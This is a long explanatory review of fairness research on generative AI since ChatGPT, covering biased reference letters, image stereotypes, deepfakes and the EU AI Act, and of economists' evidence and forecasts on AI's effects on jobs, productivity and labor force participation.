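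The researcher also has to choose what to ask for. Let *Q* be a set of prompts and let *s* be a scoring rule that gives a letter *L* a 1 if it has some desirable feature and a 0 if it does not. The quantity to compare between groups is then

*R*<sub>a</sub> = P(*s*(*L*) = 1 | *A* = *a*, prompt drawn from *Q*).

This looks like a selection rate, but it depends on *Q* and *s*, which the researcher chooses. In the invented results below, one chatbot writes letters for men and women with identical records.

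| Prompt | What the scoring rule looks for | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and job only | Mentions leadership | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Name and job only | Recommends without reservation | 96% | 94% | 0.98 |
| Full résumé | Mentions leadership | 60% | 57% | 0.95 |

The chatbot would fail the four-fifths rule on the first line and pass on the other two. All three results are accurate, so a company that wanted a good score could publish the second, and a critic could publish the first.

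In 2023, Yixin Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT and another language model write reference letters, some from little more than a name and an occupation and others from a biography. The title of their paper, which begins "Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model", summarizes the kind of difference they found. They examined the style of the letters and the words used for men and women, because no single score would have covered both.

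Even a good score would not show how much harm a letter does, because that depends on who reads it. A recruiter looking for a manager might treat "warm" and "a natural leader" differently, while one who ignores adjectives would not. Measuring the effect on jobs would require tracking the letters through real hiring decisions.

For images, it can even be unclear what a fair result is. If a third of the people in some profession are women, an image generator could show women a third of the time, to reflect the workforce, or half of the time, to avoid suggesting that the job is for men. Showing them a tenth of the time fails by either standard, but showing them 40% of the time overrepresents them by the first and underrepresents them by the second.

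### Two proposed answers

One answer is to regulate how companies test and describe their models, without setting a numerical threshold. The European Union's AI Act has done this for new general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Developers must document how they built and tested a model, inform the businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content. For the most powerful models, they must also evaluate the model, look for ways to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties don't depend on a single outcome, so they suit a model with thousands of uses. But they don't specify which prompts or scoring rules are appropriate for testing fairness, so two companies could comply while testing for different things.

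In "Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models", presented at FAccT in 2023, the legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued that the law should focus on risky applications rather than the underlying model, although they thought rules against discrimination might also apply to the model's developer. Focusing on applications makes bias easier to measure. When an employer uses a language model to rank applicants, for example, researchers can again compare outcomes across groups. However, most conversations with a chatbot do not belong to any regulated application, so a stereotype that appears in millions of them would go unmeasured.

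Another answer changes the comparison itself. Michele Loi, Anders Herlitz and Hoda Heidari proposed a principle called fair equality of chances for decisions based on predictions. It starts from the features that justify treating people differently, *J*, such as an applicant's record. People who are alike in those features should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, *U*, whatever group they belong to:

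E(*U* | *J* = *j*, *A* = *a*) = E(*U* | *J* = *j*, *A* = *b*).

If nothing justifies a difference and *U* is just being selected, this criterion reduces to demographic parity. For reference letters, the criterion would require men and women with the same record to benefit equally from their letters on average. This is better than comparing all men with all women, because letters should differ when records do. It also requires researchers to state which differences are justified, which most of the papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review did not do.

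Applying the principle still requires choosing prompts, and *U* is harder to measure for a letter than for a loan. It fits stereotyped images even less well, because a picture that demeans everyone in a group may not change any individual's chances.

### A wider range of harms

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 942 papers from the FAccT conference and 833 from AIES, from 2018 to July 2025. They sorted the risks in these papers into 60 categories, which range from bias in automated decisions to emotional over-reliance on AI and the abuse of crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. They also found that malicious use was receiving more attention, and that fairness researchers now write about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and deepfakes that impersonate people. Because the categories combine all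 the years, they do not show which harms entered the field after ChatGPT.

Stereotyped output was an old concern, but it took a new form in image generators. Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary requests to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produced stereotypes even when the requests did not mention race or gender. Images of people in particular occupations exaggerated existing racial and gender imbalances. The stereotypes persisted despite attempts to prevent them, including more carefully worded prompts.

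In a 2024 FAccT paper, Messi Lee, Jacob Montgomery and Calvin Lai found that language models portrayed members of socially subordinate groups as more alike than members of dominant groups. A test that scores texts one at a time for offensive language could miss this stereotype, because no single text has to be insulting and the pattern appears only across many texts.

Sexual deepfakes raise a different problem, since the system does what its user wants and the victim is someone else. In "Deepfakes on Demand" (FAccT 2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt counted almost 35,000 image generators that users had adapted to depict particular people and then shared online. People had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Almost all of them (96%) depicted women, and the descriptions of many suggested that their makers intended them for sexual images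 made without the person's consent. Making one could require only 20 photographs and 15 minutes. An average over a model's ordinary output would not reveal this harm.

The use of creators' work moved from an anticipated harm to a current dispute. In "AI Art is Theft" (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze examined artists' complaint that companies had trained image generators on their work without permission, and concluded that the practice is an unethical kind of labor theft. The argument is moral and does not establish how much income artists lost or whether the practice is illegal. If the argument is right, it also applies to many other systems trained on people's work, including chatbots.

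Research on data labor extends the point beyond artists. Hanlin Li, Nicholas Vincent, Stevie Chancellor and Brent Hecht (2023) define data labor as any activity that produces digital records that someone can make money from. It includes paid work such as labeling images, as well as writing a product review or answering a question on a forum. Their paper sorts these activities by features such as whether people know how others will use their data and how easily a company could replace them. This is meant to help people bargain, since they are in a better position to do so when they know that a company depends on their contributions.

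Researchers have now measured the environmental impact of using AI models as well as training them. Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell (2024) ran 88 models on ten kinds of task and recorded the electricity they consumed. Generating text a thousand times took 0.047 kilowatt-hours on average, and generating a thousand images took 2.9, about 60 times as much. Classifying a thousand texts took only 0.002. General-purpose models used far more energy than specialized ones for the same task. These figures are for models available in 2023, and hardware and models have changed a great deal since, but the comparison between general-purpose and specialized models supports one of the objections in "Stochastic Parrots".

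Researchers had identified most of these harms before ChatGPT. Bender and colleagues had written about energy, and Weidinger and colleagues about creative work. The clearest addition is the mass production of sexual deepfakes, which depends on image generators that the public could not use before 2022. Concern about conversations with chatbots has also grown. In a 2025 FAccT paper listed by the Stanford AI Lab (SAIL, 2025), for example, Jared Moore and colleagues concluded that language models cannot safely replace mental health providers because they express stigma and respond inappropriately.

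ACM FAccT also widened its description of the conference's scope. In its call for 2022, it invited work on "dimensions beyond individual decisions", such as justice, policy and human rights. By 2024, it listed the material, environmental and economic effects of computing. The first call predates ChatGPT, so the organizers had begun to look beyond decision systems before generative AI gave them another reason to.

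### Work on decision systems continued

The title counts show little sign that generative AI pushed out other research. Between 2023 and 2024, titles on generative AI rose by 18 while all other titles fell by four, so most of the increase came from the conference having more papers. About a dozen titles each year named policing, courts, hiring, unemployment, lending, welfare, child protection, eviction or homelessness. The number of papers on decision systems therefore barely fell, although their share dropped from 94% to 84% if every title outside generative AI is counted as one of them.

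FAccT grew again in 2025, when the organizers broadened the list of topics and accepted 218 of 812 papers, compared with about 175 of 725 the year before (ACM FAccT, *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process*, 2025). More than half of the submissions came under the heading of evaluation, which covers tests of both chatbots and lending algorithms. The program still included subjects familiar from before ChatGPT, such as errors in biometric systems, which were part of a session on images and faces (Hausladen, *presented at FAccT 2025*, 2025). ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) still introduced FAccT as a conference on "algorithmic decision-making".

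Some of the most practical work on decision systems also came after ChatGPT, because laws on the subject had begun to take effect. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an audit comparing selection rates between groups. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it lets employers decide whether their software falls within its definition. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a company without a published audit ignored the law or was not covered by it. The four-fifths calculation is easy, but an auditor needs the employer's figures to do it.

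The two lines of research increasingly overlap because employers can use general-purpose AI to make the kinds of decisions that fairness researchers have always studied. Kate Glazko and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank versions of the same résumé, some with extra honors and activities related to disability. These additions should have helped, but GPT-4 tended to rank those versions lower. It also gave stereotyped explanations when asked for reasons, so the same system caused an allocative harm in its ranking and a representational harm in its text. Instructing GPT-4 to avoid bias against disabled people reduced the problem for most, but not all, of the disabilities tested.

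## Economists' research on work before and after ChatGPT

Economists have mostly asked whether AI will eliminate jobs and how it will affect pay, whereas fairness scholars ask who gets hired when an employer uses GPT-4 to rank résumés. Economists had been asking the same questions about robots and software for years before ChatGPT. Generative AI renewed their interest, largely because it changed which workers seemed to be at risk.

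### The earlier wave

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine learning researchers, they first judged whether machines could fully take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on these judgments, using nine measures of how much an occupation depends on skills that machines lacked, such as persuading people or working in cramped spaces. The model assigned a probability of computerization to each of 702 occupations, and Frey and Osborne called anything above 70% high risk. The probability was 79% for heavy truck drivers and about 4% for developers of software applications.

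The 47% is an estimate of the share of jobs that machines might become able to do. It is not a forecast of unemployment, because employers may find a machine too expensive and displaced workers may find other work.

Other economists objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn noted in 2016 that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne had put bookkeeping clerks' risk of automation at 98%, but in a survey of workers, only 24% of these clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues redid the estimate using individual workers' tasks and put 9% of US jobs at high risk. The two teams mostly agreed about what machines could do, so the gap between 47% and 9% arose largely because Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation alike.

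Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated the past effects of robots by comparing US local labor markets between 1990 and 2007, since some areas had more of the industries that were adopting robots. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of adults with a job by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. In Japan, however, researchers found that robots raised employment. In France, firms that bought robots hired more people while their competitors shrank, so studying only the buyers would have missed the losses.

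Economists were also writing about AI itself. In a chapter on AI and jobs for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, Bessen (2018) argued that whether automation raises or lowers employment depends on demand. Suppose new software halves the labor needed for each unit of a service, and the price also halves. The industry will need more workers if customers buy more than twice as much, but 30% fewer if they buy only 40% more.

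### How much the attention grew

There is no known yearly count of NBER papers about AI and work, so the growth in attention has to be inferred from other measures. The broadest comes from *Oil & Water?*, in which Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) searched the abstracts of roughly 80 million papers in 20 fields for terms such as "deep neural network". The share of papers that engaged with AI grew about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022, to nearly 9%, and rose in every field. The data end in the year ChatGPT was released, so almost all of this growth came before the release.

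Marginal Revolution's *AI-engaged economics papers are growing rapidly* (2025) reported the same research team's finding that the share of economics papers that are about AI or use it had risen tenfold in five years, to 5%. If this figure comes from the data that end in 2022, it also describes a rise before ChatGPT. The figure combines papers about AI with papers that use it as a tool. An economist who uses machine learning to classify old tax records would be counted, but may have no interest in AI's effect on jobs.

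The difference between using AI and studying it has become more important since then. In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) estimated that 25% to 50% of working papers contained AI writing by the summer of 2026. In an earlier post, Goldsmith-Pinkham calculated that the number of NBER working papers grew by 5% a year between 2022 and 2024 and by 9% a year between 2024 and 2026. That compounds to about 31% over four years, so the number of papers on AI would have had to grow by more than that for their share of the series to rise.

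The evidence that economists turned toward AI and work after ChatGPT is less precise. According to an abstract listed by MetaTOC, a study of more than 4,600 papers on the economics of AI found that research concentrated on supply chains, labor markets and language models, especially after ChatGPT's release. At the American Economic Association's annual meeting in January 2025, AI was "by far, the hottest topic", according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality* (2025). But The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (2026) reports that most academic economists still seem oddly uninterested in the subject, and that the center of research on it is moving out of universities. Both reports could be right if a fairly small group of economists produces much of the work and draws large audiences.

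Some of these economists have also taken up questions beyond work and income. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal propose nine "grand challenges" for economists, including safety risks and who will have the power to make decisions, as well as income distribution and the transition to new work.

### How economists score a job's exposure

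Most of the research since ChatGPT uses a model that economists developed in the earlier wave. In this task model, a firm needs many tasks done and gives each one to whichever of a worker or a machine does it more cheaply. If a worker costs *W* an hour and completes *a* units of a task in that time, while a machine costs *R* and completes *b*, the firm uses the machine when

*R*/*b* < *W*/*a*.

A clerk who earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices in that time costs $3 per invoice, so software that processes them for $1 each will replace the clerk in that task. This displacement reduces demand for labor, but two effects can offset it. Cheaper production can raise demand for the firm's output and for the tasks that people still do. New technology also creates new tasks. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in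 1940.

To apply the model to language models, economists need to know which tasks AI can do. Occupational exposure is an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, not a forecast that the job will disappear. Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues released the most widely used scores in March 2023, when three of the four worked at OpenAI or a related organization. They had both people and GPT-4 rate descriptions of about 19,000 tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without reducing quality. It counts as indirectly exposed if achieving this would require software built around the language model.

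The main score, called β, gives a full point for a directly exposed task and half a point for an indirectly exposed one:

β = (direct + 0.5 × indirect) / all tasks.

The ratings below are invented, and they apply these rules to a shortened list of tasks for a customer service representative.

| Task | Exposure | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Write replies to customers' emails | Direct | 1 |
| Turn rough notes on a complaint into a record | Direct | 1 |
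| Find an account and correct a bill | Indirect, needs the company's database | 0.5 |
| Check whether a customer qualifies for a refund | Indirect, needs order records | 0.5 |
| Chase other departments about open complaints | Indirect, needs access to internal systems | 0.5 |
| Inspect a returned product at the counter | None | 0 |

The six tasks total 3.5 points, so β is 3.5/6, or about 58%. Counting only direct exposure would give 33%, and giving indirect exposure full credit would give 83%. β in effect assumes that half of the extra software will be built. None of the three scores indicates whether the representative will answer twice as many emails or the company will employ half as many representatives.

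Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations where language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and about 19% in occupations where they could affect at least half. Higher-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. Software developers, whom Frey and Osborne had considered nearly safe, were among the most exposed workers, while most manual jobs had low scores. Clerical workers ranked high in both studies.

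Before ChatGPT, a few economists had already identified the risk to highly educated workers. In 2019, Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with job descriptions and found that AI, unlike robots, was aimed at these workers. ChatGPT made the risk much harder for economists to overlook, partly because it applied to them too. A Brookings review warns of a "narrator's bias": people who write about AI and work can see that their own jobs are exposed, which was less true when the discussion was about factories and routine office work. This bias could have made economists pay more attention to the risk without increasing the risk itself.

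Exposure also differs from use. According to Brookings, several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on actual AI use. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 American workers for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026) and found that exposure scores predict adoption fairly well across broad groups of occupations. But office staff used AI less than their scores would suggest, and managers used it more.

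### Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain

Economists also use exposure scores to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, a standard result, to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labor and capital. Under the theorem, if AI makes some tasks cheaper, the productivity gain is approximately those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by their average cost saving.

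Acemoglu took the share of exposed tasks, weighted by their economic importance, to be 19.9%, based on the scores by Eloundou and colleagues. Only some of these tasks would be worth automating within ten years. A study of computer vision had put this proportion at 23%, so the affected share is

0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%.

Experiments with AI assistants in writing and customer support suggested an average saving of 27% in labor costs. Labor accounts for about 53.5% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the saving in total costs is

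0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.144, or 14.4%.

Multiplying the two gives

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade, or 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks with a clear measure of success. Allowing for harder tasks lowered the figure to about 0.5%.

The arithmetic is simple, so most of the dispute is about the inputs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several rival estimates. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from exposure scores but made different assumptions about adoption and about how many tasks are profitable to automate. They estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, roughly seven to nineteen times Acemoglu's figure. The inputs don't have to be extreme to produce a gain of this size. If half of all tasks were exposed, half of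 those were worth automating and the average saving was 30%, the gain would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5% over ten years.

By 2026, several of Acemoglu's inputs looked too low. The exposure scores described the abilities of GPT-4 in early 2023. The 27% saving came from assistants that helped a person do a task, not from agents that do most of the work. The 23% came from a field in which companies often had to build a separate system for each use, while many companies can share the cost of a general-purpose model. Acemoglu also left out large gains from scientific discoveries because he thought they were unlikely to matter much within ten years. That assumption is harder to defend now that AI does a growing amount of research.

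The assumption of slow adoption has held up better. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a census survey in which about 20% of American firms used AI and only 5% reported any effect on employment, split equally between gains and losses. Even a capable system does little for national productivity if most firms have not worked it into their business.

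### The aggregate US picture

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab tested this with US household survey data in 2025. They used a dissimilarity index, which adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment and halves the total:

*D* = ½ Σ|*s*<sub>now</sub> − *s*<sub>before</sub>|.

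If three occupations' shares go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 46%, 31% and 23%, then *D* is ½(4 + 1 + 3), or 4%, meaning that 4% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. Gimbel and colleagues compared the years since ChatGPT's release with the early years of commercial computing (from 1984) and the commercial internet (from 1996). The occupational mix changed at a similar pace in all three periods, and Brookings notes that the pace did not accelerate after ChatGPT's release.

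Unemployment figures also show little sign of mass displacement. SIEPR reports that after 2022 the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth.

Both results rule out a large general loss of jobs, but they could easily miss losses in a small group. The dissimilarity index, for example, does not account for age, so it would not change if firms replaced every junior programmer with a senior one.

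### Young workers in exposed jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for losses of this kind in the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and first reported their results in August 2025. The latest revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure and compares people of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

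Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to where it would have been if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed jobs was therefore

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

lower. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose by 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and only 57% of them were in the more exposed jobs at the start, so a 19% shortfall among them amounts to only about 1% of all employment. This is how a serious problem for new graduates can coexist with the calm national figures.

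Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude to separate jobs in which AI mostly does the task itself from jobs in which it mostly helps a person. Employment of young workers fell only in the first group. They suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, but not knowledge gained from experience.

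According to Karger and colleagues, Davis found in 2026 that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022 but that wages there had not fallen. Average wages can hold up even when demand for labor weakens, because a firm that hires fewer juniors has a larger share of higher-paid seniors. For example, if a firm has ten juniors who earn $60,000 and ten seniors who earn $120,000, the average is $90,000. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $100,000 although nobody got a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who have data by age, also found little adjustment in base pay, which suggests that employers have so far cut the number of junior positions rather than the pay.

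### Danish evidence on adoption

An occupation's exposure score is the same whether or not a firm uses AI. To measure actual use, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. Adoption changed how people spent their time at work but had no significant effect on their earnings or recorded hours. The first version of the paper ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

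They also looked for the American pattern among young workers. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, young people's employment in exposed jobs had declined in Denmark too, but the decline was unrelated to whether their employer had adopted generative AI. If AI had caused the decline, it would probably be steeper at firms that use AI.

This is probably the best evidence against the AI explanation, but it has gaps. AI could reduce jobs even at firms that have not adopted it. A firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects to automate their work later, or it may lose business to a competitor that uses AI, as French firms did when their rivals bought robots. The surveys also ended in 2024, before capable AI agents were widely available.

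### Interest rates or AI

Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet offer higher interest rates as another explanation for the decline among young workers. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), they found that the turning point for exposed workers came months before ChatGPT. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 and had added more than five percentage points by the summer of 2023. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and firms can save money more easily by not hiring than by dismissing people. Google sells AI and has an interest in the answer, but Morgan Frank and colleagues also found that exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway.

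Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. Their August revision tests this more fully. It compares how young workers' employment changed in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms in the data from 2018 and adjusting for other differences between the occupations. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

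| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to 1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to 3.2 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. The shortfall also widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked, which suggests that rates are not the whole explanation.

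Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the interval then includes zero. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, reducing employment in exposed jobs because graduates tend to hold them. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which somewhat supports the AI explanation.

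They also acknowledge that trends in exposed and unexposed jobs already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

Interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could account for much of the early decline among young workers, and AI for more of the later decline. SIEPR finds it surprising that AI would have affected hiring in 2022, when models could do little and few firms used them, and notes that with added controls the decline is not notable until 2024.

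The most recent studies have not settled the matter. In July 2026, Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the spread of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in more exposed occupations. Their estimates pointed toward fewer postings and more layoffs, but were close to zero. Because they studied workers of all ages, their result is compatible with a decline among young workers. Hartley and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California as consistent with their result, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the same study as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

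Workers are more worried than these findings justify. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, the average respondent estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, and people who used AI at work estimated 25%.

Brynjolfsson's team now updates its main results every month on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*. In October 2026, the dashboard showed employment growing faster among young home health aides than among older ones. Their work is physical and personal, so it has little exposure to AI. A general reluctance to hire inexperienced people would not produce that pattern, although demand for care may be growing for reasons unrelated to AI.

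## What economists expect AI to do to jobs

The employment data so far are compatible with very different futures, so several organizations have asked economists what they expect. Most economists surveyed between 2023 and 2026 did not predict mass unemployment. But in July 2026, more than 200 economists called for urgent preparation for an economic upheaval that could include large-scale job losses. Economists' expectations may have changed, or they may only have become more willing to plan for a bad case.

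### Polls of leading economists

The Clark Center for Global Markets, part of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, regularly polls two panels of prominent economists, one American and one European. In 2017, before ChatGPT was released, the center asked its US panel in a poll titled *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* whether these technologies would substantially increase the number of people unemployed for long periods.

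In *AI and Productivity Growth*, a poll apparently from 2023, the Clark Center asked its European panel whether AI use over the next ten years would substantially raise the growth of income per person over the following two decades. Of the 39 panelists who voted, 21 were uncertain, 17 agreed, and Nicholas Bloom of Stanford strongly disagreed. Panelists also rated their confidence in their votes, and the center weights the votes by confidence. Bloom gave a confidence of 10, and all the panelists' scores add up to 196, so his vote counts for 5% of the weighted total. Uncertain votes make up 53% and votes to agree make up 42%.

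A panelist who answers "uncertain" may still have a view. Costas Meghir of Yale chose it with a confidence of 10, and Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth commented on a related question, "I am reasonably certain that the answer is we don't know".

*Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023) reported on a May 2023 survey of a different panel of European economists, run by two research networks, the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research. Most members thought AI was unlikely to affect employment rates in rich countries, and the rest were split over whether it would raise or lower unemployment. Most also thought AI would raise global growth to between 4% and 6% a year, from an average of 4%. According to a VoxEU column about the survey, some of the direst predictions about automation in the previous decade had not come true.

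The Clark Center put two statements about AI to its US panel in 2023 and repeated them word for word in May 2026, along with a new one about unemployment. Its *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) gives the later results.

| Expected effect of AI over the next ten years | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Also asked in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantially higher unemployment in advanced countries | 9% | almost two-thirds | 25% | No |
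| Lower earnings potential for substantial numbers of high-skilled workers | 51% | 36% | 13% | Yes |
| Substantially greater uncertainty about the returns to education | 69% | – | – | Yes |

The center's column does not compare these shares with those from 2023, but several panelists left comments both times. In 2023, according to the Clark Center, Daron Acemoglu thought higher education would most likely stay protected from AI, and Larry Samuelson of Yale thought AI might make education "all the more important". In 2026, Acemoglu wrote that AI was creating huge uncertainty about jobs, which would affect education, and Samuelson also stressed uncertainty. Comments on the pay of high-skilled workers changed much less. Acemoglu saw no good evidence in 2023 that AI was taking over highly skilled tasks, and in 2026 he called the evidence outside coding "scant". Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth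 noted in 2023 that spreadsheets had increased the demand for financial analysts, and in 2026 he still expected higher productivity to create jobs over time. These comments are too few to show how the whole panel's views changed, but turnover cannot explain the differences because the same people commented both times.

The unemployment question may also miss much of what economists fear. Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth wrote in his comment on the 2026 poll, published by the Clark Center, that technologies that displace workers have historically reduced labor force participation instead of raising unemployment. The labor force is everyone who is working or looking for work, and the participation rate is its share of the adult population. Someone who gives up looking for work lowers the participation rate but is no longer counted as unemployed.

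Suppose 620 of 1,000 adults are in the labor force and 25 of them are unemployed, a rate of 4.0%. Then 50 workers lose their jobs. If they all look for work, unemployment rises to 75/620, or 12.1%. If they all stop looking, unemployment is 25/570, or 4.4%, but participation falls from 62% to 57%. James Stock of Harvard also thought participation was more likely to fall than unemployment was to rise, so a panelist could expect many people to stop working and still disagree with the center's statement.

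### Forecasts for three scenarios

Karger and colleagues asked about participation directly in their March 2026 study, the most detailed survey of economists' expectations about AI. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The economists included people who publish on AI, specialists in technological change and well-known figures such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the responses to correct for differences between those who answered and those who did not.

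Each respondent assigned probabilities totalling 100% to three scenarios for AI in 2030. The table lists some of AI's abilities in each scenario and the average probability economists gave it. The slow-progress figure is 100% minus the other two.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Complete half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; write literature reviews like a capable doctoral student | 39% |
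| Moderate | Complete almost all software jobs that take five days; help run semi-autonomous laboratories; drive taxis wherever people can drive | 47% |
| Rapid | Outperform all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents; run a business like a competent chief executive; control robots that do nearly all household and industrial tasks | 14% |

These scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely employers use it. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents could therefore expect rapid technical progress but slow economic change, for example because of regulation or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing businesses.

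Respondents then made an overall forecast for the economy, based on everything they believed about AI and other influences, and conditional forecasts that each assumed a particular scenario had come true. The next table shows the median economist's forecasts for 2050 and, for the rapid-progress scenario, the range that economists thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual result.

| Measure in 2050 | Outside baseline | Overall forecast | Under rapid progress | 80% range under rapid progress |
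|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Labor force participation | 62.2% | 58% | 55% | 45.5% to 61% |

The growth baseline is typical of long-run forecasts by government agencies and private firms. The participation baseline comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress.

If the US economy grew by 3.5% a year instead of 2.5%, it would be worth $54.7 trillion in 2050 after adjusting for inflation, about 25% more. But under rapid AI progress, economists expected the gains to be very uneven, with the richest tenth of households owning 75% of the nation's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, a share last seen in 1939. They also expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would cause about half of the total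 fall, equivalent to about 10 million jobs.

### Why the overall forecast stays mild

An overall forecast is roughly an average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by their probabilities:

*Y* = *p*<sub>slow</sub>*Y*<sub>slow</sub> + *p*<sub>moderate</sub>*Y*<sub>moderate</sub> + *p*<sub>rapid</sub>*Y*<sub>rapid</sub>.

If participation is 55% in the rapid scenario and 58% overall, the average for the other two scenarios must be

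(58 − 0.14 × 55)/0.86 ≈ 58.5%.

The possibility of rapid progress therefore lowers the overall forecast by only about half a percentage point. The same calculation gives growth of about 2.3% in the other two scenarios, so the possibility of rapid progress adds less than 0.2 points to the overall growth forecast. These figures are approximate because the published forecasts are medians, which do not average exactly.

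The overall forecast would barely change even if economists came to think the worst case was much more likely. If they raised the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and changed nothing else, their forecast for participation would fall from 58% to about 56.7%. A newspaper might well report this as another mild forecast, although the economists would now see a 50% chance of losing 10 million jobs to AI.

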